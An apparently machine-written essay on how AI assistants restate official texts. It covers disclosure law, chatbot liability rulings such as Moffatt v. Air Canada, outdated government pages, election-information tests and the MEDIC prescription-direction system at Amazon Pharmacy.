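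The Truth in Lending Act, the statute behind Regulation Z, protects lenders who use the CFPB's model forms. Lenders may delete information that the Act doesn't require, or rearrange the form, as long as this doesn't affect its substance, clarity or meaningful sequence. The protection doesn't cover the numbers, so a lender who copies a model form word for word but enters the wrong finance charge is still liable. Regulation Z is stricter for most mortgages and requires lenders to use a standard form for the estimate of costs.

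Borrowers who take out certain loans against their homes have three business days to cancel, but the period can last up to three years if the lender fails to give proper notice of this right.

All these duties fall on the collector or lender. An assistant that a borrower consults independently can paraphrase the notice without anyone losing a safe harbour, and it should be judged on whether the paraphrase is accurate. A lender's own assistant can also explain the notice, but the lender must still deliver the notice itself, and the assistant's explanation can undermine that notice.

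In Bartlett v. Heibl (1997), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a debt-collection letter broke the law even though its notice closely followed the statute's wording. The letter, from a lawyer, gave Curtis Bartlett one week to pay or make arrangements if he wanted to avoid legal action. Below the signature, it set out his right to dispute the debt within 30 days. The court ruled against the letter because it didn't explain how the two deadlines fitted together, and Judge Posner drafted a safe-harbour letter for collectors to use. An assistant that quotes a notice perfectly and then adds "but you should really pay by Friday" would create the same conflict.

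### What a chatbot must say about itself

Some laws now prescribe disclosures for chatbots. In 2025, New York enacted the first US law on AI companions, systems that simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user. An earlier bill prescribed the exact wording of a statement that the companion was a computer program, not a human being, and unable to feel human emotion. The enacted law drops that wording and requires the operator to state clearly, in speech or writing, that the user is not communicating with a human. The operator must do so at the start of an interaction, though it need not give this opening notice more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

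California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also does not prescribe exact wording. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give a clear notice that it is artificially generated and not human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, then at least every three hours it must also repeat this information and suggest taking a break.

Both rules allow equivalent wording, so in principle the companion could deliver the notice in character, but letting it do so would be unwise. A model playing a devoted girlfriend might say "I'm not like other people", which is true but doesn't tell the user what the notice is meant to convey. The operator can avoid this by choosing one plain sentence, having a lawyer check it, and using ordinary software to display it on schedule.

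### If hardly anyone reads the notice

Curtis Bartlett won a lawsuit over a letter he had never read, because the penalty he sought didn't depend on whether the letter had misled him. Federal courts have since become stricter about requiring proof of harm.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider consider people like Bartlett typical. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandatory disclosure is among the most common forms of regulation and among the least successful. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people notice it, understand it and use it to decide better. Each step often fails. A single notice can contain too much to absorb, and even a short one competes for attention with all the others a person receives. Many people read poorly or struggle with numbers, and many would rather not study the decision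 at all. Lawmakers keep adding disclosures because they cost the state little and almost nobody objects to them.

They think simplifying the text doesn't fix the method, because a mortgage is still complicated when described in short sentences. They also think most people want advice from someone who understands the subject and have little use for the data behind that advice.

The evidence that people don't read disclosures is strong, at least for standard contracts. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. The experiment with five Miranda warnings is arguably a stronger reason to doubt that disclosure works, because those defendants paid attention and still kept their misconceptions.

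Other studies show that some disclosures work. James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo, economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, tested a redesigned mortgage disclosure in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007). People using it answered about 80% of questions about the loan correctly, compared with about 61% for those using the existing forms. They had the form in front of them, so this measures what a careful reader can find. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse measured behaviour in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011). When payday lenders showed customers how the fees in dollars would add up over several months, they borrowed about 11% less over the next four months. The effect was modest, but it came from a few figures shown at the moment of borrowing.

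Another reply is that a disclosure can help people who never read it. Richard Craswell argues in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013) that some disclosures work by pushing sellers to improve what they offer, so tests of individual readers can miss the benefit. That is plausible for a price that rival lenders can undercut, but it is hard to see how such pressure would help a debtor facing a deadline or a suspect being questioned by police.

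Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique is persuasive about long notices that arrive when people have no use for them, but weaker against a short notice about one decision. An assistant can bring a long notice closer to the short kind by reading the whole document when the user has a question, finding the sentences that matter, and explaining how they apply to the user's situation. The official notice is still necessary because the assistant needs a reliable text to work from. But if regulators required the assistant to recite the full notice in every conversation, they would overload users again.

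The assistant can't help people who throw the letter away, and it may give bad advice, especially if it belongs to the company that is owed the money. For the debtor with the validation notice, a good answer would quote the sentence about writing and explain that a phone call won't stop collection. It could then check that she has understood. Rogers and Drogin recommend asking suspects what they remember about their rights, since a "yes" to "do you understand?" proves little. *Oral Miranda Warnings* (2008) applies the same idea in a model warning at second-grade level, designed to get suspects to show how well they have understood each right. The assistant could ask the debtor what she plans to do next, and if she says she'll phone, it should point her back to the word "write".

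## Air Canada's chatbot and other restatements of official rules

Air Canada's website once gave a customer two versions of the same rule. Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died in Ontario. They asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot offered more than the airline's policy allowed, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal over the difference.

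### The chatbot's sentence and the page it linked to

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces part of the chatbot's answer from Moffatt's screenshot. The chatbot told customers who needed "to travel immediately or have already travelled" that they could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", which excluded requests made after the trip. Fox Business, in *Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong info*, quoted the page's statement that the policy "does not allow refunds for travel that has already happened". The chatbot's restatement changed the page's meaning by presenting a refusal as an offer with a deadline.

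Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee put the discounted fare at about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee said anything about claiming the discount later. Moffatt bought both flights at full price and applied for the refund on 17 November, within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

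### What Moffatt had to prove

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result.

On negligence, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed the customer a duty of care because of their business relationship, and that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal didn't discuss what care would have been enough, so companies can't use the decision to work out how much testing they should do.

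Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal said the airline hadn't explained why the policy page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, so it found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable. This seems right, since the chatbot's link offered more information about the fares and gave no hint that the page contradicted the chatbot's answer. People follow a link when they think something is missing, and Moffatt seemed to have everything they needed.

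The airline also denied liability for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called that "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website.

Air Canada's last defence was its tariff, the document that sets out its contract with passengers. It described the relevant terms but didn't submit them. Although the airline had written the contract, the tribunal wouldn't accept its paraphrase without seeing the text.

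The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 Canadian: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. It made two $10 errors in calculating the damages. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, a total of $1,640.36, but the decision gives $1,630.36. It also overstates the discounted price of the outbound flight by $10. On the tribunal's own figures, Moffatt should have received $670.88 in damages. An assistant should still say that Air Canada had to pay $812.02, because the order fixes that amount, but it would repeat a mistake if it simply quoted the decision when asked how much Moffatt lost.

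### The limits of the ruling

Nobody established whether a language model wrote the sentence. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. Moffatt used it less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer-service chatbots chose from answers that staff had written in advance. If Air Canada's worked that way, staff may have written the incorrect sentence and the software may have reproduced it word for word.

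The decision binds no other court. The tribunal handles small claims of up to $5,000, as the law firm Lerners explains, and Business Law Today notes that the ruling "is not a court decision". Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the tribunal decided the case on paper. An airline that submitted its tariff and evidence of how it tested its chatbot would have a better defence.

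### Would a quotation have prevented the loss?

The chatbot probably would have helped Moffatt by quoting the exclusion for travel that has already happened. Moffatt could then have asked for the discount before booking, or decided not to go. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at short notice if they had known they would have to pay full fare.

Quoting only the part of the page that offers reduced fares would have been better than falsely promising that the customer could claim later, though it might have led to the same loss. The quotation would have been accurate, but a grieving customer who had to fly the next morning could easily have read about the discount, bought a ticket and expected to claim it afterwards.

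Moffatt might still have won in that case, because an accurate excerpt could be a misrepresentation if it was misleading. But Air Canada's argument about the link would have been stronger, because the linked page would have completed the chatbot's answer instead of contradicting it. The argument would have been stronger still if the chatbot had added that the discount has conditions on when to apply and that the customer should read them before booking. The safest answer would have quoted the exclusion and explained that Moffatt needed to arrange the fare before flying.

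Another advantage of quoting the policy page is that the company has only one text to correct. Air Canada's representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. If the chatbot has a separate set of answers, somebody has to remember to update them every time the policy changes.

### Later rulings in Germany and China

The closest later case concerns a company's description of its own doctors. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, sued Aesthetify, which sells cosmetic treatments, and published the May 2026 judgment of the higher regional court in Hamm. Aesthetify's chatbot had wrongly told a visitor that the company's two directors, who practise as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When the visitor asked again, the chatbot gave the directors two other specialist titles that don't exist.

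The company said the chatbot used only material such as its website texts and FAQs, and both sides agreed that these contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. But the website had advertised the genuine specialist titles of other doctors at the company. The chatbot may have attributed one doctor's title to another, although the company argued that nobody could determine the cause.

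Aesthetify's defence resembled Air Canada's. The company argued that the chatbot acted autonomously, and that people know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' correct profiles anyway. The court upheld the claim in full and treated the answers as the company's own conduct. It found that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot, because after the complaint the company had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist. The filter is crude, because it could also stop the chatbot from describing a real specialist correctly. Quoting the relevant doctor's profile would avoid both errors. In June, the law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final, with permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

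Sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries of other people's pages that appear above its search results. The overviews had linked a publishing group to subscription scams, and the publishers said that Google's system had confused them with unrelated companies. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court found that some of the claims, including the alleged links to those companies, appeared in none of the pages that the overview cited. Google argued that readers could tell from the source links and the AI label that they should check for themselves. The court disagreed because an overview looks like a complete answer and casual readers have no reason to look further.

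The court's distinction between listing and rewriting matters to anyone designing an assistant. In Germany, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages is liable only after somebody notifies it of an obvious violation, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* The Munich court held that Google lost this protection by composing a new text. Schneier and Sanders (2026) defend the same distinction in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, arguing that a company that rewrites other people's words makes editorial choices, as a newspaper does, and should answer for them.

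That gives search companies a reason to quote, but quotation marks wouldn't have fixed this overview, because an exact quotation from a warning about one company is just as damaging under another company's name. The court also objected to the overview arranging material under headings that no source contained, so a page of arranged quotations might lose the protection too. Google plans to appeal, according to Security Management, and says the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate.

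China's Hangzhou Internet Court ruled the other way in January 2026. A chatbot had invented a campus of a real university and promised the user 100,000 yuan if its information was wrong. He sued the chatbot's operator for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* reports that the court held that the promise didn't express the company's intentions. According to Sixth Tone, users must prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm.

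The Canadian and Chinese cases are more alike than their different results suggest. Moffatt also had to prove fault and a loss, and won damages for a careless statement, not enforcement of a promise. But Moffatt could show that an airline's statement about its own fares led to the purchase of two full-price tickets, whereas the Chinese company ran a general chatbot that got a fact about someone else wrong.

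### An out-of-date fee from an official page

Quoting a page exactly doesn't help if the page is out of date. Two content specialists at the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT), Di Tunno and Starr (2026), describe such a case in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*. A Google search for the cost of setting up a charity in the UK produced an AI overview that gave £40 by post or £13 online. Since 1 February 2026, the fees for incorporating a company have been £124 by post and £100 online.

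The main government page on registering a company was correct, but Google's system had taken its figures from a neglected page on GOV.UK, the government's website. That page matched the search better because it mentioned the word "charity". If the overview reported the page accurately, it faithfully paraphrased a page that was wrong. Quoting the page word for word would have repeated the two wrong figures with the added authority of a government source. Even the current fees would mislead someone who wanted to set up a charity as an unincorporated association, since that kind of charity doesn't register as a company.

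In Moffatt's case, Air Canada's policy page was right, so comparing the chatbot's restatement with it would have revealed the error. A comparison with the old GOV.UK page would not have revealed the error in Google's overview. Someone had to find the newer page and know that it took precedence.

DBT decided to remove the old pages. Its staff found 150 that were supposed to give current information but had no owner, no updates in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time. They considered adding a banner saying the pages were out of date, but people in user research had skipped such banners, and the team wanted to be sure that AI systems wouldn't use the text. They redirected the pages instead, some to copies in the National Archives. A reader then asked whether AI companies' software could still find the old figures in the archive, but the post doesn't include an answer.

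In an earlier DBT post, *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness* (2025), Leary argued that the department should worry less about chatbots and more about the quality of its own pages, which it can control. That is sensible advice for a department, but GOV.UK had 700,000 pages in early 2024 and has grown since, so the developer of a search tool is better placed to compare two government pages that disagree and show the user the date of the one it chose.

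DBT has seen chatbots take figures from press releases after the official guidance had changed. A press release from 2023 may be accurately dated and have been correct when it came out, but that doesn't show whether its fee is still current. DBT is testing a box on its guidance that confirms a recent review and gives the date of the next one, which is more useful to an assistant than the publication date.

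### Wrong and outdated voting rules

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR story published before the US midterm elections of November 2026, drew on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to the nonprofit's own summary, Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in the October sample were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. One of Claude's answers gave registration deadlines in Michigan that were later than the real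 ones.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises what the companies told NPR. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared this interface with the website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected to an experiment designed to elicit a particular response, apparently meaning NPR's separate attempt to get chatbots to suggest candidates. Meta, which was only in NPR's test, pointed to its spending on safety.

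The 13.9% figure combines wrong and outdated answers, so it can't show how many errors better quoting might prevent. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) counted them separately in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. In June they asked six models with web search 15 questions about voting in each of ten states. Of the English answers, 6% were outdated, another 6% were wrong in some other way, and 16% were incomplete or unclear. The researchers picked states with recent changes and disputes, so the national rates may be lower. They also judged answers against current law, not against the pages the models read, so some of the "wrong" answers may have faithfully repeated errors in those pages.

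One of their examples shows how a rule can go out of date. Arizona normally gives voters five business days after a federal election to fix a problem with the signature on a postal ballot, but a temporary law shortened this to five calendar days for 2026. Five of the six models gave the old deadline, which for the election on Tuesday 3 November would be Tuesday 10 November instead of Sunday 8 November. Quoting the older provision exactly would have given voters the same wrong date.

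All six models said, in at least one of two languages, that Pennsylvania officials could reject a postal ballot just because the date on its outer envelope was missing or wrong. A court had ruled in 2025 that they couldn't. Such a ruling can change a law's effect without changing its text, so an assistant that checks only that it has quoted the latest version of the statute will still mislead the voter.

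Other errors were omissions. Utah asks postal voters for four identifying digits, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to related questions, only 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained that a ballot without them could still count. Quoting the current rule in full would have helped.

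Citing official pages did not guarantee accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best scores, with 89% and 84% of their English answers accurate and complete, but government sources made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's. Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete. Looking something up helps, but a government address in a citation doesn't show that the page is current.

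OpenAI's remedy, described in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), is to connect ChatGPT to voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles deadlines and requirements with state and local officials and monitors changes throughout the election period. An assistant can quote such a source with some confidence because somebody is responsible for noticing when a court or legislature changes the rule. Few organisations do this for company registration fees or parking permits, so for most official rules an assistant will have to look for a newer page and tell the user how old its source is.

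## Medication directions in an online pharmacy: when copying the original is also unsafe

Doctors write prescription directions for pharmacists, so copying them word for word onto the bottle would confuse many patients. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "500 mg before procedure". A patient with a bottle of tablets can't tell from this how many to take. The pharmacy's version, "take one tablet by mouth before procedure", gives the number, but it is correct only if each tablet contains 500 mg. If the pharmacy dispenses 250 mg tablets, the patient needs two. An assistant that has only the doctor's note doesn't know the tablet strength, so it can't safely copy or reword the note.

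One wrong word in the new version can kill a patient. People with rheumatoid arthritis or severe psoriasis usually take methotrexate once a week. If a technician types "take 20 mg by mouth once daily" instead of "once weekly", the patient gets seven times the intended dose, which can stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells. *Acute methotrexate toxicity in a patient with psoriasis* cites a study of Danish registers that identified 173 methotrexate errors. Nearly two-thirds of the errors caused harm, and nine patients died. In 31% of the errors, the patient received the drug daily.

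Patients and professionals easily mistake weekly schedules for daily ones because weekly schedules are uncommon, according to *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate*. Many of the pharmacists in its surveys had come across overdoses caused by this mistake. *Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate* reports that a patient in England died after accidentally taking a higher dose every day, which led to an NHS inquiry in 2000. The inquiry made 28 recommendations, but similar incidents continued across Europe.

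Patients themselves can also mistake a weekly dose for a daily one. *A Case Report on Iatrogenic Methotrexate Toxicity* describes a woman whose rheumatologist had prescribed 15 mg once a week. She took that amount every day for five days, as three 2.5 mg tablets twice a day.

### How pharmacies reword prescriptions

When pharmacy staff restate a text, they make the same kinds of errors as language models. Wolf, Shekelle and colleagues, in *Variability in Pharmacy Interpretations of Physician Prescriptions* (2009), had doctors write identical prescriptions for four common drugs and filled them at six pharmacies in each of four US cities. Of the 85 labels they collected, 6% omitted how often to take the drug. One read simply, "Take 1 tablet by mouth for high cholesterol."

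The prescriptions for alendronate, an osteoporosis drug that can damage the gullet, told patients not to lie down for at least 30 minutes after taking it, but half the labels left this out. Another prescription allowed one or two ibuprofen tablets three times a day, but one pharmacy wrote "Not to exceed 4 times a day", which raises the daily maximum from six tablets to eight. Some additions were helpful. The doctors had prescribed a total of six antibiotic tablets, one to be taken twice a day, and one pharmacy added "for 3 days".

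The sample is small and old, but it shows that an automated system should be compared with real labels, which were far from perfect.

### Repeating the words and counting the tablets

A patient may misunderstand even a complete and accurate label. In a 2006 study, Terry Davis, Michael Wolf and colleagues showed five labelled bottles to 395 patients at three clinics in poor communities and asked how they would take each drug. About a fifth of the answers were wrong, most often about the dose. The medical news site MDedge reported that patients commonly thought they should give a child a tablespoon of amoxicillin, three times the teaspoon on the label.

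The researchers asked patients to explain one label, "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", and then to count out the tablets for one day. Overall, 84% explained it correctly. Among patients with low literacy, 71% explained it correctly, but only 35% counted out four tablets. A fifth of the patients who read well also got the count wrong. Patient Care Online's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients* reported the gap between explaining and counting as if it applied to all the patients and all five labels, which makes the problem look worse than it was.

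Later studies tested different wording. In interviews with 359 adults, 89% understood directions that named a part of the day, such as the morning, compared with 61% for directions that gave a number of times per day and 53% for intervals in hours. Researchers then developed the Universal Medication Schedule, which divides the day into morning, noon, evening and bedtime. Instead of "twice daily", the label might read "1 tablet in the morning and 1 tablet at bedtime". In a test with 500 patients, this wording made little difference for once-a-day drugs, but for drugs with three daily doses it raised the share of correct answers from 44% to 91%.

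The benefit was smaller when patients used the labels at home. In a trial at eight health centres in northern Virginia, 845 patients with diabetes or high blood pressure received either a pharmacy chain's usual label or a new one with the standard times, larger type and more white space. In interviews after nine months, 86% of those with the new label could describe how to take all their drugs correctly, compared with 77% of the others. Fewer than half of the English speakers completed that interview, and Spanish speakers showed no clear benefit. The new label did not make patients as a whole more likely to take their pills as prescribed, but three-quarters of the drugs were once-a-day, so there was little for clearer timing to improve. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* includes a pilot trial with 76 hospital patients, which found no significant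 difference.

The standard times add information that the doctor didn't give. If the prescription says "twice daily", somebody has to decide whether morning and bedtime suit that drug. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality publishes standard directions in several languages. Its *Explicit and Standardized Prescription Medicine Instructions* tells pharmacists to confirm that a translation is medically appropriate for the patient before they print it.

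Pharmacies have also found the wording hard to adopt. For *Efficiency, Efficacy, and Power in the Implementation of a Medication Adherence Aid*, Cherian, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) interviewed pharmacists in a publicly funded US health system that had tried to use it. They found that inadequate technology, pressure to work efficiently and professional hierarchies had all hindered adoption.

### How MEDIC builds a direction

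At Amazon Pharmacy, technicians retype each doctor's direction in a standard form that patients can follow, and a pharmacist checks the result. If the pharmacist finds an error and sends the direction back, that counts as a near miss. Pais and colleagues developed MEDIC ("medication direction copilot") to suggest the wording to the technician. It divides a direction into a verb, a dose, a route into the body, a frequency and any extra information, such as the reason for taking the drug.

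Suppose a rheumatologist prescribes 2.5 mg methotrexate tablets with the note "8 tabs po qwk for RA". Software first applies hundreds of rules based on pharmacists' knowledge to expand abbreviations and correct typing errors, which should turn the note into "8 tablets by mouth once weekly for rheumatoid arthritis".

A small language model then labels the parts. "8 tablets" is the dose, "by mouth" the route, "once weekly" the frequency and "for rheumatoid arthritis" the reason. The researchers trained the model to extract what the doctor wrote, including any mistakes, so the next step could compare it with a drug catalogue.

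In the last step, software fills gaps from the catalogue and puts the parts in a fixed order. The rheumatologist's note has no verb, but the catalogue can supply "take" for a tablet, so the technician sees "Take 8 tablets by mouth once weekly for rheumatoid arthritis."

MEDIC makes no suggestion if the direction fails any of five safety checks.

| MEDIC stops if | Example for the methotrexate tablets |
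|---|---|
| A part conflicts with the drug catalogue | "Apply 8 tabs qwk" |
| A part has more than one value | "4 tabs in the morning and 4 in the evening, qwk" |
| There is a dose but no verb, and this drug needs one | "8 tabs po qwk", if the catalogue has no verb to add |
| There is no frequency | "Take 8 tabs po for RA" |
| There is no dose for a tablet or capsule | "Take po qwk for RA" |

The model in the second step only labels words already in the text, so it can't replace "weekly" with "daily". But a faulty rule in the first step could misread "qwk", or the doctor could have written "daily" by mistake. Only the check against the catalogue could catch either error, and only if methotrexate's entry specifies a weekly frequency. The catalogue has values for only some parts of each direction, so the pharmacy would have to make sure it includes the frequency for methotrexate.

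MEDIC can also compare the doctor's note with the technician's entry, part by part, and warn of any mismatch. It flagged 95.1% of 795 errors that pharmacists had caught. Every direction in this test contained an error, so the test couldn't measure how often MEDIC would raise false alarms. Pais and colleagues also acknowledge that MEDIC performed differently in live use.

### The prescriptions that MEDIC refused

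The researchers compared MEDIC with two models that write the whole direction themselves. One was T5, an older model that they trained further on 1.5 million doctors' notes paired with pharmacist-approved directions. The other was Claude 2.1, a general model from 2023, which they gave instructions and up to ten examples. Reviewers checked each system's suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted the errors that would have caused a near miss if a technician had used the suggestion. T5 had 1.51 times as many as MEDIC, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 2.31, so its true disadvantage may have been slight. The best version of Claude had 4.38 times as many as MEDIC.

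MEDIC beat T5 overall because it gave no direction for the prescriptions on which T5 did worst. It suggested a direction for about 80% of the 1,200 prescriptions. T5 did better on those, with 0.58 times as many near misses as MEDIC, perhaps because it had learned from far more examples. T5 was better at correcting grammar and handling complicated extra information.

Suppose MEDIC made 100 such errors in total. T5 would have made about 58 on the prescriptions that MEDIC accepted and 151 overall, which leaves 93 on the fifth that MEDIC refused. T5's error rate on the refused prescriptions was therefore about six times its rate on the others:

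(93 ÷ 20) ÷ (58 ÷ 80) ≈ 6.4.

The multiple is approximate because Amazon's confidentiality rules led the researchers to round the 80% to the nearest 20%. The difference arose because T5 wrote a direction even when the note was incomplete, and its confidence scores remained misleadingly high.

The same figures suggest that T5 would have beaten MEDIC if it had written directions only for the prescriptions that passed MEDIC's checks. MEDIC would still have had to extract the parts, because its checks depend on them. The count also favors MEDIC because a refusal counts as no error, even though a technician must then write the direction without a suggestion and may get it wrong.

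Automatic scores of text quality would have favoured T5. These scores measure how closely a text matches a reference version, so writing "every 12 hours" instead of "every 4 hours" lowers the score only slightly. Mohsen Bayati, one of the researchers, explains in Stanford's *AI 'copilot' reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (2025) that models are likewise penalised little during training for changing a weekly dose to a daily one. The researchers therefore had pharmacists judge how dangerous each error was. MEDIC and T5 did not differ significantly in the number of severe errors, but Claude with ten examples had almost six times as many as MEDIC. One of Claude's directions added an extra dose of insulin at bedtime, which could be lethal.

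Claude 2.1 is long out of date, and the test also put it at a disadvantage. The researchers gave it the doctor's note without any details of the drug and told it to suggest a direction anyway. Even a pharmacist couldn't work out the number of tablets from "500 mg before procedure" alone. In a smaller trial with invented notes, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro also guessed missing details, such as "by mouth". All the models improved when the researchers added information from the catalogue, although they still failed on the hardest notes.

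### The result in live use

Amazon Pharmacy then replaced its existing software with MEDIC for a trial period, and near misses involving directions fell by 33%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed. Near misses are also only a proxy for harm, because the pharmacist catches them before they reach the patient. The researchers had no direct feedback from patients about the new directions.

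Amazon had an interest in the result. It employed several of the authors, ran the pharmacy and supplied the data. Because of its confidentiality rules, the paper compared near-miss rates without giving the rates, so an outsider can't tell whether MEDIC's suggestions were wrong once in 20 prescriptions or once in 2,000.

Later accounts of the study misstate some of its numbers. On AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, the summary *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* gives the reduction as 3% instead of 33%. Stanford reports that the other models made "between 50% and 400% more errors", but 4.38 times as many is 338% more.

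### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* (Reis, Albergaria and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian study, tested models on the related task of writing explanations to go with prescriptions. In the study, 62 doctors, nurses and dentists prescribed for invented patients and then rated the explanations without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4's explanations had a median score of 88 out of 100, yet in 15 of 66 evaluations (23%) the professional thought the text could lead the patient to use the drug incorrectly. A high median score can therefore hide a serious problem. Some of these judgments may be wrong, since the professionals often disagreed widely.

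The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with and without official patient leaflets. With the leaflets, the share of evaluations that found vague or contradictory instructions fell from 35% to 17%. The leaflets made no clear difference to how often evaluations found instructions that could lead to incorrect use. The paper reports 19 such cases in 66 evaluations for each version but gives the share as 22.8%, although 19 out of 66 is 28.8%. The researchers plan to let prescribers accept, edit or delete each explanation before the patient sees it.

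GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are now old. *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Pharmacists in Prescription Review Tasks* (2025) evaluated 18 models released between November 2024 and May 2025, but it tested how well they found errors in prescriptions, which is a different skill from writing directions. The study also used the results to fine-tune a model that was better at detecting complex errors.

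Some developers still prefer to connect the model to a trusted source of drug facts, as MEDIC does. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to check prescriptions against a purpose-built drug database. The system's developers say that using a language model directly for this work is "untenable" because such models get facts wrong and their answers are hard to trace.

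Other projects focus on extracting the parts of a direction. *Automatic Posology Structuration* (2025) applies language models to French prescriptions. *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025) includes a template where the model fills in the daily quantity and the drug's strength, with a separate field for the directions. Keeping the original text is sensible because anyone who doubts an extracted number can check it against the source.

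A system must also recognise when information is missing. In *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure*, researchers deliberately kept directions that gave no usable daily dose, so each method had to detect them. T5 might have done badly on such a test.

### Answering a patient's question

When a patient asks an assistant how to take a drug, the assistant should start from the label that the pharmacist approved, because the doctor's note may give the dose in milligrams when the patient has to count tablets. It can quote the label and then explain it: "That means two tablets in the morning and two in the evening, so four a day." Software can check the explanation's dose, unit, route and frequency against the label before the patient sees it. It should accept "every week" for "once weekly" but reject "every day". It should also check that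 the explanation includes any warnings.

If the label omits the frequency, as the cholesterol drug's label did, the assistant shouldn't fill in the usual frequency for that drug. The doctor may have chosen a different one, so the patient needs to ask the pharmacist.

*Using AI to improve medication safety* (Westbrook, Wabe and Raban, 2024), a commentary on MEDIC, argues that translating prescriptions into plain English doesn't go far enough to reduce patients' mistakes. The tablet-counting experiment supports this. As with the debt-collection notice, the assistant should check that the patient has understood its explanation, here by asking how many tablets she will take tomorrow. A patient who takes methotrexate weekly should answer "none" on six days out of seven.

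Comparing fields works best for short directions. More than 98% of the directions in Amazon's data had at most one value for each part, and the researchers left out the rest, which carry a higher risk of error. For "one tablet in the morning and two tablets before bedtime", software has to record which dose belongs to which time. A course of steroids whose dose falls every few days needs a schedule. Extra information is also difficult to standardise, because doctors can write almost anything in that part of a direction, and it was the most common source of error among the 795 near misses. Longer texts, such as the hospital drug guides that researchers have tried rewriting with AI, contain many more instructions and conditions than MEDIC's few fields can hold.

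## Rewriting the NHS Injectable Medicines Guide

Nurses prepare and give most of the intravenous drugs on UK hospital wards, and many look up the method in the NHS Injectable Medicines Guide. This website covers more than 350 medicines, and people open it about three million times a year. Each entry explains how to prepare the drug, what to dilute it with and how fast to give it. Mistakes are common at every step. *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals’ Guidelines* cites studies that found at least one error in 35–48% of intravenous doses, although in one study 90% of the errors were unlikely to cause harm.

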